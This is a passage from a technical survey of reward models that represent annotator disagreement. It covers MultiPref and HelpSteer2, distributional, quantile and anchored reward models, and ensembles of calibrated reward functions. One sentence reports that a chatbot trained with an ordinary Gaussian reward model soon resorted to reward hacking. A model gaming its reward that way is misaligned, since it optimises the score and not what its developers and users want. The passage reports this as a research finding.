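where $u_i$ is juror $i$'s rating. When $\alpha$ is 0, this is the average rating. As $\alpha$ grows, the lowest ratings count for more, until only the least satisfied juror matters. For example, ratings of 7, 7 and 1 beat three ratings of 4.5 when $\alpha$ is 0, but lose once it exceeds about 0.42.

Such a benchmark could also supply a training signal, because a language model can learn to maximize the jury's combined score. A model that predicts individual annotators' judgments could then serve as a reward model. Sorensen and colleagues didn't build one, and they point out that predicting each juror accurately may take a lot of data and that one person's rating of 4 may not mean the same as another's.

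### Two datasets with every annotator's judgment

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, released the individual annotations behind two existing datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with support from the datasets' creators. They collected no new labels, but the existing ones had previously been public only in combined form. Prabhakaran and colleagues had asked for this kind of release in 2021.

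| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs of responses | About 10,000 | About 12,000 |
| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Task | Choose a response or a tie, and mark the preference as slight or significant | Score each response from 1 to 5 |
| Annotators in total | 189, through Prolific | About 1,000, through Scale AI |
| Agreement (weighted kappa) | 0.268 | 0.389 |
| Pairs with diverging preferences | 39% | 24% |

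*ResponseRank* (2025), which presents a method for learning how strong preferences are, counts 10,461 pairs from 5,323 prompts in MultiPref and reports that about 26% of the dataset's annotations are ties. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots. The standard version of HelpSteer2 left out the samples on which annotators disagreed most.

Zhang and colleagues classify a pair of responses as having diverging preferences if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every annotator chose a tie or had only a slight preference. For HelpSteer2, they treated a one-point difference between an annotator's scores for the two responses as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

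One dissenter is enough to make a pair diverge, so the 39% figure alone doesn't show that people want different things. If four annotators shared the same taste but each picked the wrong response one time in ten, they would fail to agree on 34% of pairs. The case for real differences in taste therefore depends on why the annotators disagreed.

### Ten causes of disagreement

The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then independently labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset to test the list.

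| Cause | What annotators disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task underspecification | Which reading of a vague prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much knowledge to assume | 10% | 10% |
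| Safety | Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Refusals because a task is beyond the model | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether an answer is better than a refusal | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse or refuse | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Whether a response has a mistake, and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

A pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%. When one user asked whether gold or silver makes a better necklace for a gift, annotators had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Another user wanted a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", and there seems to be no correct choice between the two poems.

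Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual tastes rather than annotation errors. They attribute more than 75% of it to factors such as length, complexity and how annotators interpret vague prompts. The examples support this, but the figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The error category covers mistakes in the responses, such as a wrong algorithm, that some annotators missed or forgave. None of the ten causes of disagreement they list covers an annotator who clicked carelessly or would choose differently the next day. Because two responses nearly always differ in length, a careless vote could easily be classified as a disagreement about verbosity.

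The researchers also inferred annotators' reasons from the text. They didn't ask annotators to explain their choices, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues had done for inference labels, or give anyone the same comparison twice. The three researchers agreed moderately well on the causes of disagreement, with a kappa of 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. This suggests that the categories are usable, but people can agree on a plausible reason for a vote even when the annotator had none.

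### Confident about contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues then trained standard Bradley–Terry reward models based on Llama 3 8B, one on majority labels and another on every annotator's label. The table shows the average probability each model gave to the response it preferred, on 500 MultiPref pairs not used in training.

| Pairs | Number | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
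| No annotator rejects the majority's choice | 127 | 0.786 | 0.669 |
| Most annotators choose a tie | 141 | 0.663 | 0.580 |
| Diverging preferences | 178 | 0.798 | 0.663 |
| Diverging, with significant preferences both ways | 74 | 0.820 | 0.690 |

Both versions were about as confident on pairs that divided annotators as on pairs that didn't, and slightly more confident when annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. On HelpSteer2, the reward models were a little less confident on pairs that divided annotators. The version trained on every label had a confidence of 0.678 on those pairs and 0.718 on the others.

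This seems to conflict with the fact that a Bradley–Terry loss over every vote is a soft-label loss, which is lowest when the model predicts the actual split. Training on every vote did remove most of the overconfidence. Over all 500 pairs, the model trained on majority labels gave its preferred response an average probability of 76.2%, but its preference matched only 66.3% of annotators' labels. For the model trained on every vote, the figures were 64.7% and 64.8%. However, training on every vote lowered confidence on all kinds of pairs instead of mainly on the contested ones.

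A reward model with a single score per response can represent an even split between two responses only by giving them the same score, as it would if everyone found them equally good. A developer can pick either response when people are indifferent, but not when half of them strongly object to each one.

### Adding ties and strength of preference

To separate the two cases, Zhang and colleagues used a mean-and-variance reward model. Like the Gaussian model from 2023, it outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response. They changed the loss in two ways.

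The first change uses ties and strength of preference. Each label an annotator can give corresponds to a range of the difference between the two scores, $r_A - r_B$. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and anything larger is a significant preference for A. Negative differences work the same way for B. The model can therefore predict what share of annotators will choose each label. Training again uses soft labels, with five labels instead of two, and minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and actual shares.

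The additional labels carry information that a plain vote lacks. Suppose two responses have the same mean score, so that annotators would split 50/50 if they had to choose. The predicted labels still depend heavily on the spread:

| Standard deviation of each score | Tie | Slight preference, either way | Significant preference, either way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| 2 | 14% | 26% | 60% |

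Fixed cut-offs also give the scores a scale. The five labels make it possible to tell a small gap with no spread from a larger gap with a wide spread, which can't be done from votes alone. This works only if annotators use "slight" and "significant" consistently and the scores follow a Gaussian distribution.

The second change allows the two scores to be correlated. The 2023 loss assumes independent scores, even when two responses are similar. Zhang and colleagues instead use

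$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\rho\, s_A s_B\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation. Suppose A's mean is 1 point higher and both standard deviations are 2. With independent scores, A is higher 64% of the time. With a correlation of 0.8, the shared part of the variation cancels out and A is higher 79% of the time.

The researchers set $\rho$ to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant they tuned. This is a rough stand-in for similarity. If two responses both mention the Pell Grant and every annotator prefers the slightly clearer one, there are no ties, so $\rho$ is zero and the model has the same problem as the 2023 model. The correlation also applies only during training, because new responses have no annotator labels to calculate it from.

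### A five-way classifier

HelpSteer2 allows a simpler design, because annotators scored each response separately. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict what share of annotators would give a response each score from 1 to 5. The expected score shows which response is better. To measure how divisive a response is, they multiply the predicted probability of a 1 by that of a 5:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Expected score | Divisiveness |
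| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bland response | 5% | 15% | 60% | 15% | 5% | 3 | 0.0025 |
| Polarizing response | 40% | 5% | 10% | 5% | 40% | 3 | 0.16 |

Like the categorical variant from 2023, this classifier can represent a distribution with two peaks. It also doesn't need to infer scores from comparisons. But its predicted spread will include differences in how generously annotators score, which comparisons remove.

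### How well they detected disagreement

The researchers measured how often a reward model's preference matched the annotators' individual labels (accuracy) and how well the model detected disagreement. For the second, they used the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen diverging pair as more contested than a randomly chosen pair on which annotators agree. Guessing gives 0.5. For reward models with a single score, they treated a small gap between the scores as the sign of disagreement. For the mean-and-variance models, they compared the gap between the means with the two standard deviations.

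| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every label | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| 2023 mean-and-variance method | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| New mean-and-variance method | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Five-way classifier | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

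The new mean-and-variance model was as accurate as Bradley–Terry and better at detecting disagreement. The classifier detected disagreement best but was slightly less accurate.

An AUROC of 0.615 is modest, since the model puts the two kinds of pair in the wrong order 38% of the time. The comparison with single-score models also depends on the rule that a small gap between their scores indicates disagreement. On MultiPref, large gaps were a better sign of disagreement, perhaps because responses that divide people tend to differ in obvious ways. Nemotron, an existing 70-billion-parameter single-score model, had an AUROC of 0.400. Reversing the rule would have given it 0.600, nearly as good as the new model, although nobody would have known to do that before seeing the results. On HelpSteer2, reversing the rule makes little difference and the distributional models keep their lead.

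The advantage over the 2023 method is mostly in accuracy. The two differ by only 0.009 in detecting disagreement on HelpSteer2, which means little with 147 diverging pairs in the test set. The 2023 method's accuracy of 0.533 is puzzling, because Siththaranjan and colleagues had found the same kind of model about as accurate as a standard one on Anthropic's data. Its loss doesn't account for ties or strength of preference, but neither does the Bradley–Terry loss, so the model may have trained badly here.

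These models all learn from individual annotators' judgments, but without information about which annotator gave which label. Like a soft label, their predictions show the spread of judgments about a response but not who would dislike it. Papers by other researchers, including *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* and *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), have since used these datasets to train and test reward models with different kinds of distribution.

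### Using disagreement to clean a benchmark

Zhang and colleagues used their reward models to examine benchmarks in which one language model judges the responses of others, rather than to train a language model. On MultiPref, such a judge picked a winner in 73.8% of diverging pairs and 73.1% of the pairs on which annotators agreed.

This matters for developers who adopt a consistent policy for contested requests. When annotators disagreed about whether to answer or refuse, the judge preferred the compliant response in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. Among refusals, it favored those that suggested a solution or professional help over plain statements that the model couldn't comply. In a separate test with vague prompts, it scored responses that covered several interpretations 8.48 out of 10 on average, and clarifying questions 6.94. The judge therefore favored Overton pluralism, but asking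 a question can be just as sensible.

The researchers then used their classifier to find contested prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. Of the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and another eight were underspecified. The benchmark's judge preferred the complying response in all 21 cases. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing such prompts from general benchmarks.

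Basile and colleagues argued in 2021 against testing models only on items where annotators agree. Zhang and colleagues cite that paper, but use a model of disagreement to select those items for a benchmark. They do this because they object to a judge that favors one side when people disagree. A benchmark that scored contested prompts fairly would satisfy both groups. Until one exists, removing those prompts also removes the evidence of how a chatbot behaves when people disagree.

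### From the labels to the language model

Researchers can keep annotators' labels separate without valuing disagreement. *RE-PO* (2025) uses MultiPref's annotator IDs to estimate each person's reliability, with an EM-style procedure like Dawid and Skene's, and gives less weight to labels from people rated unreliable when training a language model. It reports better results than ordinary training on a benchmark scored by an automatic judge. But such judges pick a winner even when people are divided, so a higher score doesn't show that the method gave less weight only to careless annotators.

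In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether keeping disagreement changes the trained language model. They recruited 1,095 annotators in the United States and Germany. Each read five responses to prompts about gender and rated them on a five-point scale for toxicity, helpfulness, emotional awareness and two other qualities. An uncensored language model wrote the responses, and was sometimes told, for example, to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy. The 1,761 items had about three annotators each, and annotators gave different ratings in 85% of cases, compared with the 96% expected if three people chose ratings at random.

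They then trained seven language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters with direct preference optimization (DPO). This method trains a language model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Its loss has the Bradley–Terry form, but in place of a reward score it uses how much more likely the language model has become to give a response than it was before training. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, rated the toxicity of the results from 0 to 1. These are the average changes in toxicity for five ways of handling the same ratings:

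| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
| --- | --- |
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each item, rounded | −0.229 |
| The most frequent rating for each item | −0.158 |
| The first annotator's rating | −0.146 |
| Unanimous items only | −0.039 |

Using every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is informative and that using it improves safety.

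The second row of the table casts doubt on that explanation. Ratings of 1, 3 and 5 have the same average as three ratings of 3, so averaging discards the disagreement, yet it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. Majority voting is also a poor method for three annotators and five options, because there is no most frequent rating when all three differ. The researchers picked one at random in those cases, which may be why the result was so close to that of using the first annotator alone. The unanimous set would also have been much smaller, with only about 260 of the 1,761 items, because annotators disagreed on 85% of them. The experiment is good evidence against discarding ratings, but weak evidence that a language model benefits from knowing how annotators disagreed.

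Toxicity is also an indirect measure of pluralism, because a model could become more polite while serving the same people as before. The researchers also tried a method that turns ratings into rewards, but they used only DPO to compare ways of handling disagreement. When both methods also trained on emotional awareness, the reward-based method barely changed toxicity in their tests (−0.020, compared with −0.159 for DPO).

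The annotators' demographics had a smaller effect. Language models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. The paper reports that men rated responses "18% less toxic" than women did, but this figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.82. If 50% of women rated a response above some level of toxicity, about 45% of men would. The reported 44% difference between Black and white annotators' ratings of emotional awareness is also a difference in odds, equivalent to 50% of one group and 59% of the other rating a response above a given level.

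### When several responses are acceptable

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, question whether comparisons record the right information. They recruited 20 Malaysians to judge responses to 107 prompts on local issues, such as the use of Malay in a private company. Each prompt had three responses and was shown to three people, who marked every response as acceptable or not and gave a reason, instead of choosing a winner. The motivating example is the date of Malaysia's independence, for which a sensible answer can be either 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

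For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), more than one response was accepted by at least two of the three people. Chua and colleagues argue that a reward built around a single winner would discard the other responses that a majority accepted. These responses often had reasonable justifications. For a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three people accepted practical advice, and two also accepted a response that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

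The 79% figure mostly reflects how readily people accepted responses, since they accepted 65% of the 963 responses they judged. If each person had accepted each response with that probability, whatever its content, about 80% of prompts would have had more than one response with majority support. Chua and colleagues checked for indiscriminate acceptance and found that people who accepted more responses were no less likely to agree with the majority. This result and the written reasons are some evidence against indiscriminate acceptance, but the count alone can't show whether the prompts had several valid perspectives or people were generally tolerant.

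They trained neither a reward model nor a language model. Their description of a single winning response fits the later stages of RLHF better than the reward model itself. A reward model scores every response, so it can give high scores to two responses that everyone accepts. The language model stops producing one of them when training pushes it towards the highest score, however small the difference. For 44 of the 107 prompts, no response was the unique winner, so the choice between the leading responses was arbitrary.

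Three annotators who would happily accept either of two responses may still split two to one when they have to pick one. The resulting data look the same as if each side found the other's choice unacceptable. The MultiPref dataset records ties and slight preferences, which catch some of these cases, but a tie doesn't show whether the annotator liked both responses or neither.

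## Reward distributions from other fields, 2024–2026

A reward model can also borrow its distribution from fields that have no annotators. In a video game, an agent's return is the total reward it will collect from now on, with later rewards counting for less. Ordinary reinforcement learning estimates the average return of each action. If a jump earns 10 points half the time and nothing otherwise, the estimate is 5, a result the jump never produces. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Bellemare, Dabney and Munos trained an agent to learn a probability for each of 51 possible returns instead. The distributions obey

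$$Z(s, a) \overset{D}{=} R(s, a) + \gamma Z(s', a')$$

where $Z(s,a)$ is the uncertain return from taking action $a$ in situation $s$, $R$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next situation and action. The $D$ means that both sides have the same distribution. Later researchers replaced the fixed list of returns with quantiles. The variation in this work comes from chance events in a game with one agreed scoring rule. Reward models could copy the output formats, but their designers had to find something else for the distribution to describe.

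### A loss for ordered categories

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling*, used a list of categories. Their reward model predicts what share of people would put a response in each of six, and each category has a fixed reward:

| Category | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Helpful, harmless | 1 |
| Neutral, harmless | 0.5 |
| Unhelpful, harmless | −1 |
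| Helpful, harmful | −1 |
| Neutral, harmful | −1.5 |
| Unhelpful, harmful | −3 |

"Neutral" is for responses that give the necessary information but add little value.

Cross-entropy, the usual soft-label loss, ignores the order of the categories. It depends only on the probabilities the model gives to the categories people chose, and not on where the rest of the probability went. Suppose 90% of people call a response helpful and harmless, and 10% call it neutral and harmless. Two models both predict 90% for the first category and only 1% for the second, but they put the remaining 9% in different places:

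| Where the remaining 9% goes | Cross-entropy | Optimal-transport loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unhelpful, harmless | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Unhelpful, harmful | 0.56 | 0.32 |

The optimal-transport loss is the cheapest way to move the predicted probability until it matches the actual shares. Moving a share $T_{ij}$ from category $i$ to category $j$ costs that share times the difference between their rewards:

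$$L = \min_{T} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,|r_i - r_j|$$

This is the Wasserstein distance, which the 2025 disagreement competition also used to score predicted ratings. It penalizes the second model more because mistaking "neutral" for "harmful" is a worse error than mistaking it for "unhelpful".

However, the loss doesn't penalize a model for confusing labels that have the same reward. "Unhelpful, harmless" and "helpful, harmful" both have a reward of −1, so a model could predict that 30% of people find a response unhelpful when those people actually find it harmful, and the loss would not change.

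Optimal transport also needs several judgments of each response, which cross-entropy doesn't. Suppose 70% of people would call a type of response helpful and 30% neutral, all would call it harmless, and the training data has one vote per response. If the model predicts a share $q$ for "helpful", the average loss is 0.5 × (0.7(1 − $q$) + 0.3$q$), which is lowest at $q$ = 1. The model would therefore learn to predict that everyone finds such responses helpful. With cross-entropy, it would learn to predict 70% from the same votes.

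Li and colleagues lacked real crowd data, so they trained their reward model on one language model's guesses about how people disagree. They took 12,000 pairs of responses from the helpful and harmless data that Bai and colleagues had collected, and asked a commercial language model to estimate how a varied population would sort each response into categories. This gave them a full distribution for every response. They then had the language model answer as particular people and added those votes in a running tally, which they call a Bayesian update. If six of ten simulated people chose a category and an eleventh does too, its share rises from 60% to 64%.

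The chatbot's training used only the average reward from each predicted distribution, not the spread. A response that everyone calls neutral and harmless gets 0.5, the same as one that 75% call helpful and 25% call unhelpful. The average reflects how strongly people feel, which a Bradley–Terry model fitted to votes can't do reliably. But the designers, not the annotators, decided how bad each category is.

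Li and colleagues did test the resulting chatbots on real people. Five versions of Llama 2 answered prompts from a dataset they had not trained on, and people picked the best of the five answers:

| Version | Share of wins |
| --- | --- |
| No reinforcement learning | 13.6% |
| Standard Bradley–Terry reward model | 17.0% |
| Distributional, cross-entropy loss | 17.8% |
| Distributional, Wasserstein loss | 21.9% |
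| Distributional, optimal-transport loss | 29.7% |

Five equally good versions would each win 20% of the time. The best version clearly did better than the standard one, but predicting a distribution didn't by itself produce a large gain, since the cross-entropy version won only 0.8 percentage points more often than Bradley–Terry. The last two losses are closely related, so the gap of nearly eight points between them may partly reflect variation between training runs. The test measured which answers people liked, and didn't compare the predicted shares with the shares of real people who would choose each category.

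### Quantiles of a score

In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka (2024) represented the reward distribution with quantiles, the other format from distributional reinforcement learning. A quantile is the value below which a given share of outcomes fall. If three of ten people rate a response 1 and seven rate it 5, the 20% quantile is 1 and the 50% quantile is 5. A distribution with two peaks therefore appears as a jump between quantiles.

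To estimate the quantile $\tau$, quantile regression penalizes a guess $q$ differently depending on whether the true score $y$ is above or below it:

$$L_\tau(y, q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ (1 - \tau)(q - y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

For the 90% quantile, the penalty is 0.9 for guessing one point too low and 0.1 for guessing one point too high. The best guess is the value that only a tenth of scores exceed.

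Dorka's reward model predicts evenly spaced quantiles for each of several attributes, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. It takes features from a frozen Llama 3 model and adds a linear layer for each quantile. A separate network sets each attribute's weight based on the prompt. The final reward distribution is the weighted average of the attributes' quantiles.

Dorka calls the result a mixture, but it comes from averaging quantiles, which can hide a conflict between attributes. Suppose a response is certain to score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and the two attributes have equal weight. Every quantile of the average is 0.5, so the final distribution has no spread. A true mixture would have two peaks, at 0 and 1, as one would expect if half the annotators cared only about helpfulness and half only about harmlessness.

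According to Dorka, the spread represents aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that more data would not remove, and is motivated by people having different values. But quantile regression can learn a spread without several people scoring the same response, by using single scores on many responses that the model represents similarly. With a frozen language model and linear layers, two responses of quite different quality may have similar representations, and the difference between their scores then becomes part of the spread. The spread therefore combines disagreement and inconsistency with differences in quality that the model failed to capture. A better model would remove that last part, so the spread isn't strictly aleatoric.

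On RewardBench, a test of which of two responses a reward model prefers, Dorka's model scored 91.2 and a Bradley–Terry model on the same base scored 83.6. ArmoRM, which also predicts attribute scores and weights them but outputs single numbers rather than distributions, scored 90.8. Most of the improvement over Bradley–Terry therefore doesn't depend on predicting a distribution, and RewardBench uses only the average reward.

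Dorka also used the distribution to train a language model, which Siththaranjan and colleagues had not done. The training maximized the average of $-e^{-\lambda r}$ over the distribution of rewards $r$, which penalizes low rewards heavily. With $\lambda$ = 2, a response with a reward of 0.5 for everyone scores −0.37, and one with a reward of 0 for half of people and 1 for the rest scores −0.57. Dorka reports that the trained model gave fewer extremely bad responses than one trained on the average reward. This is a good reason to predict a spread, whether the spread reflects disagreement between annotators or only the reward model's own mistakes.

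### Different spreads, same choices

Dorka's model is trained on scores. Gaussian reward models, such as the mean-and-variance model from 2023, are usually trained only on comparisons, which don't fully determine the spread. Suppose response A's mean is 1 point above response B's and both standard deviations are 1. The model predicts that 76% of people will prefer A. It makes the same prediction if the gap is 2 points and both standard deviations are 2.

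*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that multiplying every mean and standard deviation in a reward model by the same positive number changes none of its predictions, and neither does adding a constant to every mean. Comparisons therefore can't show whether a standard deviation of 2 is large, however much data a developer collects.

For ranking responses, this ambiguity is fairly harmless. If every score doubles, the response with the best 1% quantile is still the best. A more troublesome ambiguity is which of the two responses people disagree about, because the predicted choice depends only on the sum of their variances. In each row here, A has a mean of 1 and B a mean of 0:

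| Standard deviation of A | Standard deviation of B | Share predicted to prefer A | 1% quantile of A | 1% quantile of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 76% | −1.33 | −2.33 |
| 1.4 | 0.2 | 76% | −2.26 | −0.47 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 76% | 0.53 | −3.26 |

A cautious rule based on the 1% quantile picks A in the first and third rows and B in the second, but we could not distinguish the rows with any number of votes on this pair. Comparing more responses to the same prompt would help. Four responses give six pairs and, after the free constant and scale are fixed, six unknowns, so at least four are needed before the vote shares could determine all the spreads. Many preference datasets have only two responses per prompt. Sharing a neural network's parameters across prompts narrows the possibilities, but the spread then depends partly on the network's design.

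The problem also occurs with non-Gaussian distributions. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that assigns a probability to each rating on a fixed scale and learns from comparisons. Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 9 and people split evenly between responses A and B. The model fits these votes perfectly if it puts all of A's probability on 5 and splits B's evenly between 1 and 9. It fits equally well with A and B swapped, so the votes don't show which response is divisive.

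The researchers were mainly concerned that comparisons don't show whether either response is good. They labeled some responses good, normal or bad and trained the model to put its probability in the matching part of the scale. Average scores on four benchmarks changed by −0.3 to +0.7 points, depending on the size of the model. A single label also suits some responses badly. For example, if half of people think a response is good and half think it is bad, labeling it "normal" doesn't reflect anyone's view.

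### Two anchors

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* uses similar labels to determine the spread. Each response gets two yes-or-no labels, called anchors, for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold $t_1$ and whether it exceeds a high threshold $t_2$. If a response's score is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the probability of exceeding threshold $k$ is

$$q_k = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu - t_k}{s}\right)$$

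There are two probabilities and two unknowns, so one can solve for both. With $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$,

$$s = \frac{t_2 - t_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = t_1 + s\,z_1$$

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of people would put a response above the low threshold and 50% would put it above the high one, then $z_1$ is 1 and $z_2$ is 0, which gives a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. If the first figure were 98% instead, the mean would still be 1, but the standard deviation would fall to about 1. Zhang and colleagues had used a similar idea when they set fixed cut-offs between ties, slight preferences and significant ones. But anchors apply to one response at a time, so they also show which response has the wider spread.

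The paper also proves that, under standard assumptions, the estimated means and spreads approach the true ones as the data grows. The error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha + d)}$, where $n$ is the size of the smaller of the two datasets (comparisons and anchors), $\alpha$ measures how smooth the true functions are, and $d$ is the number of features. With $\alpha$ = 2 and one feature, 32 times as much data cuts the error to a quarter. With $\alpha$ = 2 and 3,000 features, a realistic number for a language model, the same increase cuts the error by about 0.2%. The theorem shows that the spread can be learned in principle, but it is little help in predicting how well a real reward model will learn it.

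The larger difference between the proof and the practice is where the anchors come from. The proof requires labels that vary as people's judgments do, so that 84% of the labels for some response might be "above the low threshold". The researchers instead took one score per response, from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges, and set the thresholds at fixed percentiles of those scores. Each response therefore always gets the same label, even if people disagree about it, and the spread set by these anchors is the reward model's uncertainty about another model's score. Asking several people whether each response is good, normal or bad would meet the proof's requirement, and the researchers mention human annotators as an option.

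For reward models trained on MultiPref, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 71.7% with a Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares to 80.4% with anchors from one of the language-model judges. But on a benchmark of real people's preferences, accuracy fell from 59.3% to 58.2%. The average squared error of the predicted probabilities on that benchmark was 0.239 with anchors and 0.236 without. Predicting 50% for every pair would give 0.25. When the models were trained on another dataset, HelpSteer3, anchors improved accuracy on both benchmarks, though only by half a percentage point on real people's preferences.

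An ordinary Gaussian model did about as well as Bradley–Terry, which fits the argument that comparisons alone can't make good use of a spread. However, the anchored model was also trained on a stronger model's judgments of response quality, which the baselines did not receive. A Bradley–Terry model trained on the same judgments would have shown how much of the gain came from determining the spread. The same question applies to the reinforcement learning results, where the anchored models kept improving a chatbot while the ordinary Gaussian model soon led to reward hacking. Another reward model, not people, judged those chatbots.

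### A committee of reward functions

A different kind of distribution comes from social choice theory. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a weighted set of reward functions, each of which gives every response a single score. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for any two responses, A and B, the weighted share of reward functions that score A higher equals the share of annotators who prefer A.

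In the population where 60% rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, a single Bradley–Terry model scored B above A, although most people prefer A. Two reward functions, one for each ranking and weighted 0.6 and 0.4, get all three comparisons exactly right. They also handle two similar responses that mention the Pell Grant, because each function can score the clearer one higher.

Halpern and colleagues measure the error as the average squared difference between the two shares,

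$$\text{E}\left[\left(\sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}[r_j(y_A) > r_j(y_B)] - p(y_A, y_B)\right)^2\right]$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the weight of reward function $r_j$, the bracket after the bold 1 counts as 1 when $r_j$ prefers A and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is the share of annotators who prefer A.

A small set of reward functions can roughly match a population's preferences. If each function exactly copied the preferences of a randomly chosen annotator, the expected squared error with $k$ functions would be at most $1/(4k)$, for the same reason that pollsters can rely on a sample. With 25 functions, the bound is 0.01, or a typical miss of 10 percentage points, however large the population. But nobody can observe an annotator's complete preferences. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable unless P = NP, even with just one prompt and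 known vote shares.

They also prove that one can remove reward functions with extreme views without losing much calibration. This is less reassuring than it sounds because a reward function counts as extreme only if it disagrees with annotators more than twice as often as the best possible one does. In MultiPref, the majority on a pair averages 63% of annotators, so the best possible reward function disagrees with annotators at least 37% of the time, and the threshold is at least 74%. Even a reward function that sided with the minority on every pair would disagree only 63% of the time, so no reward function counts as extreme on this dataset.

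The method doesn't use annotators' identities. Halpern and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since people's preferences shift with context and demographic groups explain only part of them. However, the reward functions may not match any real person's preferences. Different populations can produce identical vote shares, so the researchers look for any set of reward functions that matches the shares and don't try to recover the real groups. A user who picks the resulting chatbot closest to their own views might be choosing a combination of views that no actual person holds.

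To build a set in practice, they train one reward function on the annotators' shares, then train each new one on whatever error remains. If 70% of annotators prefer A and the first reward function votes for A, the set's prediction is 100% and the remaining error is −0.3. The second reward function fits that best by voting for B, after which weights of 0.7 and 0.3 reproduce the split. (As written, the rule depends on the order of the responses. With B listed first, the remaining error is +0.3, and the second reward function would fit it by voting for A again.)

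They tested sets of up to eight reward functions, all based on Llama 3 8B, on four datasets. On prompts not used in training, two to four reward functions already had a lower error than any single reward function could achieve. That is an undemanding standard, because a single reward function must predict 0% or 100% for every pair. If a share $m$ of annotators is in the majority, its squared error is at least $(1 - m)^2$. Always predicting 50% gives an error of $(m - 0.5)^2$, and the first minus the second is $0.75 - m$. Two reward functions with exactly opposite rankings and equal weights would always predict 50%, so the average majority share shows whether such a useless pair would also pass:

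| Dataset | Judgments per pair | Average majority | Best single reward's error minus the error of always predicting 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiPref | 4 people | 63% | 0.12 |
| HelpSteer2 | 3.5 people | 74% | 0.01 |
| PersonalLLM | 10 model-based scores | 76% | −0.01 |
| Reddit summaries | 7.6 people | 84% | −0.09 |

On MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the useless pair would beat the best single reward function. The Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' project are the only dataset where passing the test clearly shows that the set learned something about how people disagree. The main comparison also omits the most natural baseline, a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same shares, which needs only one reward function.

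The reward functions within a set ranked responses differently from each other, with the smallest differences on the Reddit data. Halpern and colleagues take these differences as a sign that the functions capture distinct preferences, but functions that had each learned a lot of noise would also differ.

### Predictions against repeated human ratings

*Diffusion Reward Models* has the most direct test of whether a predicted distribution of scores resembles the distribution of people's scores. It uses a method from image generation, where a diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a picture remains. Here the same process turns noise into a set of scores for 19 attributes, guided by a frozen language model's representation of the prompt and response. Running it 32 times gives 32 sets of scores, which form the distribution. The design doesn't require the distribution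 to have a single peak or the scores to come from a fixed list of ratings.

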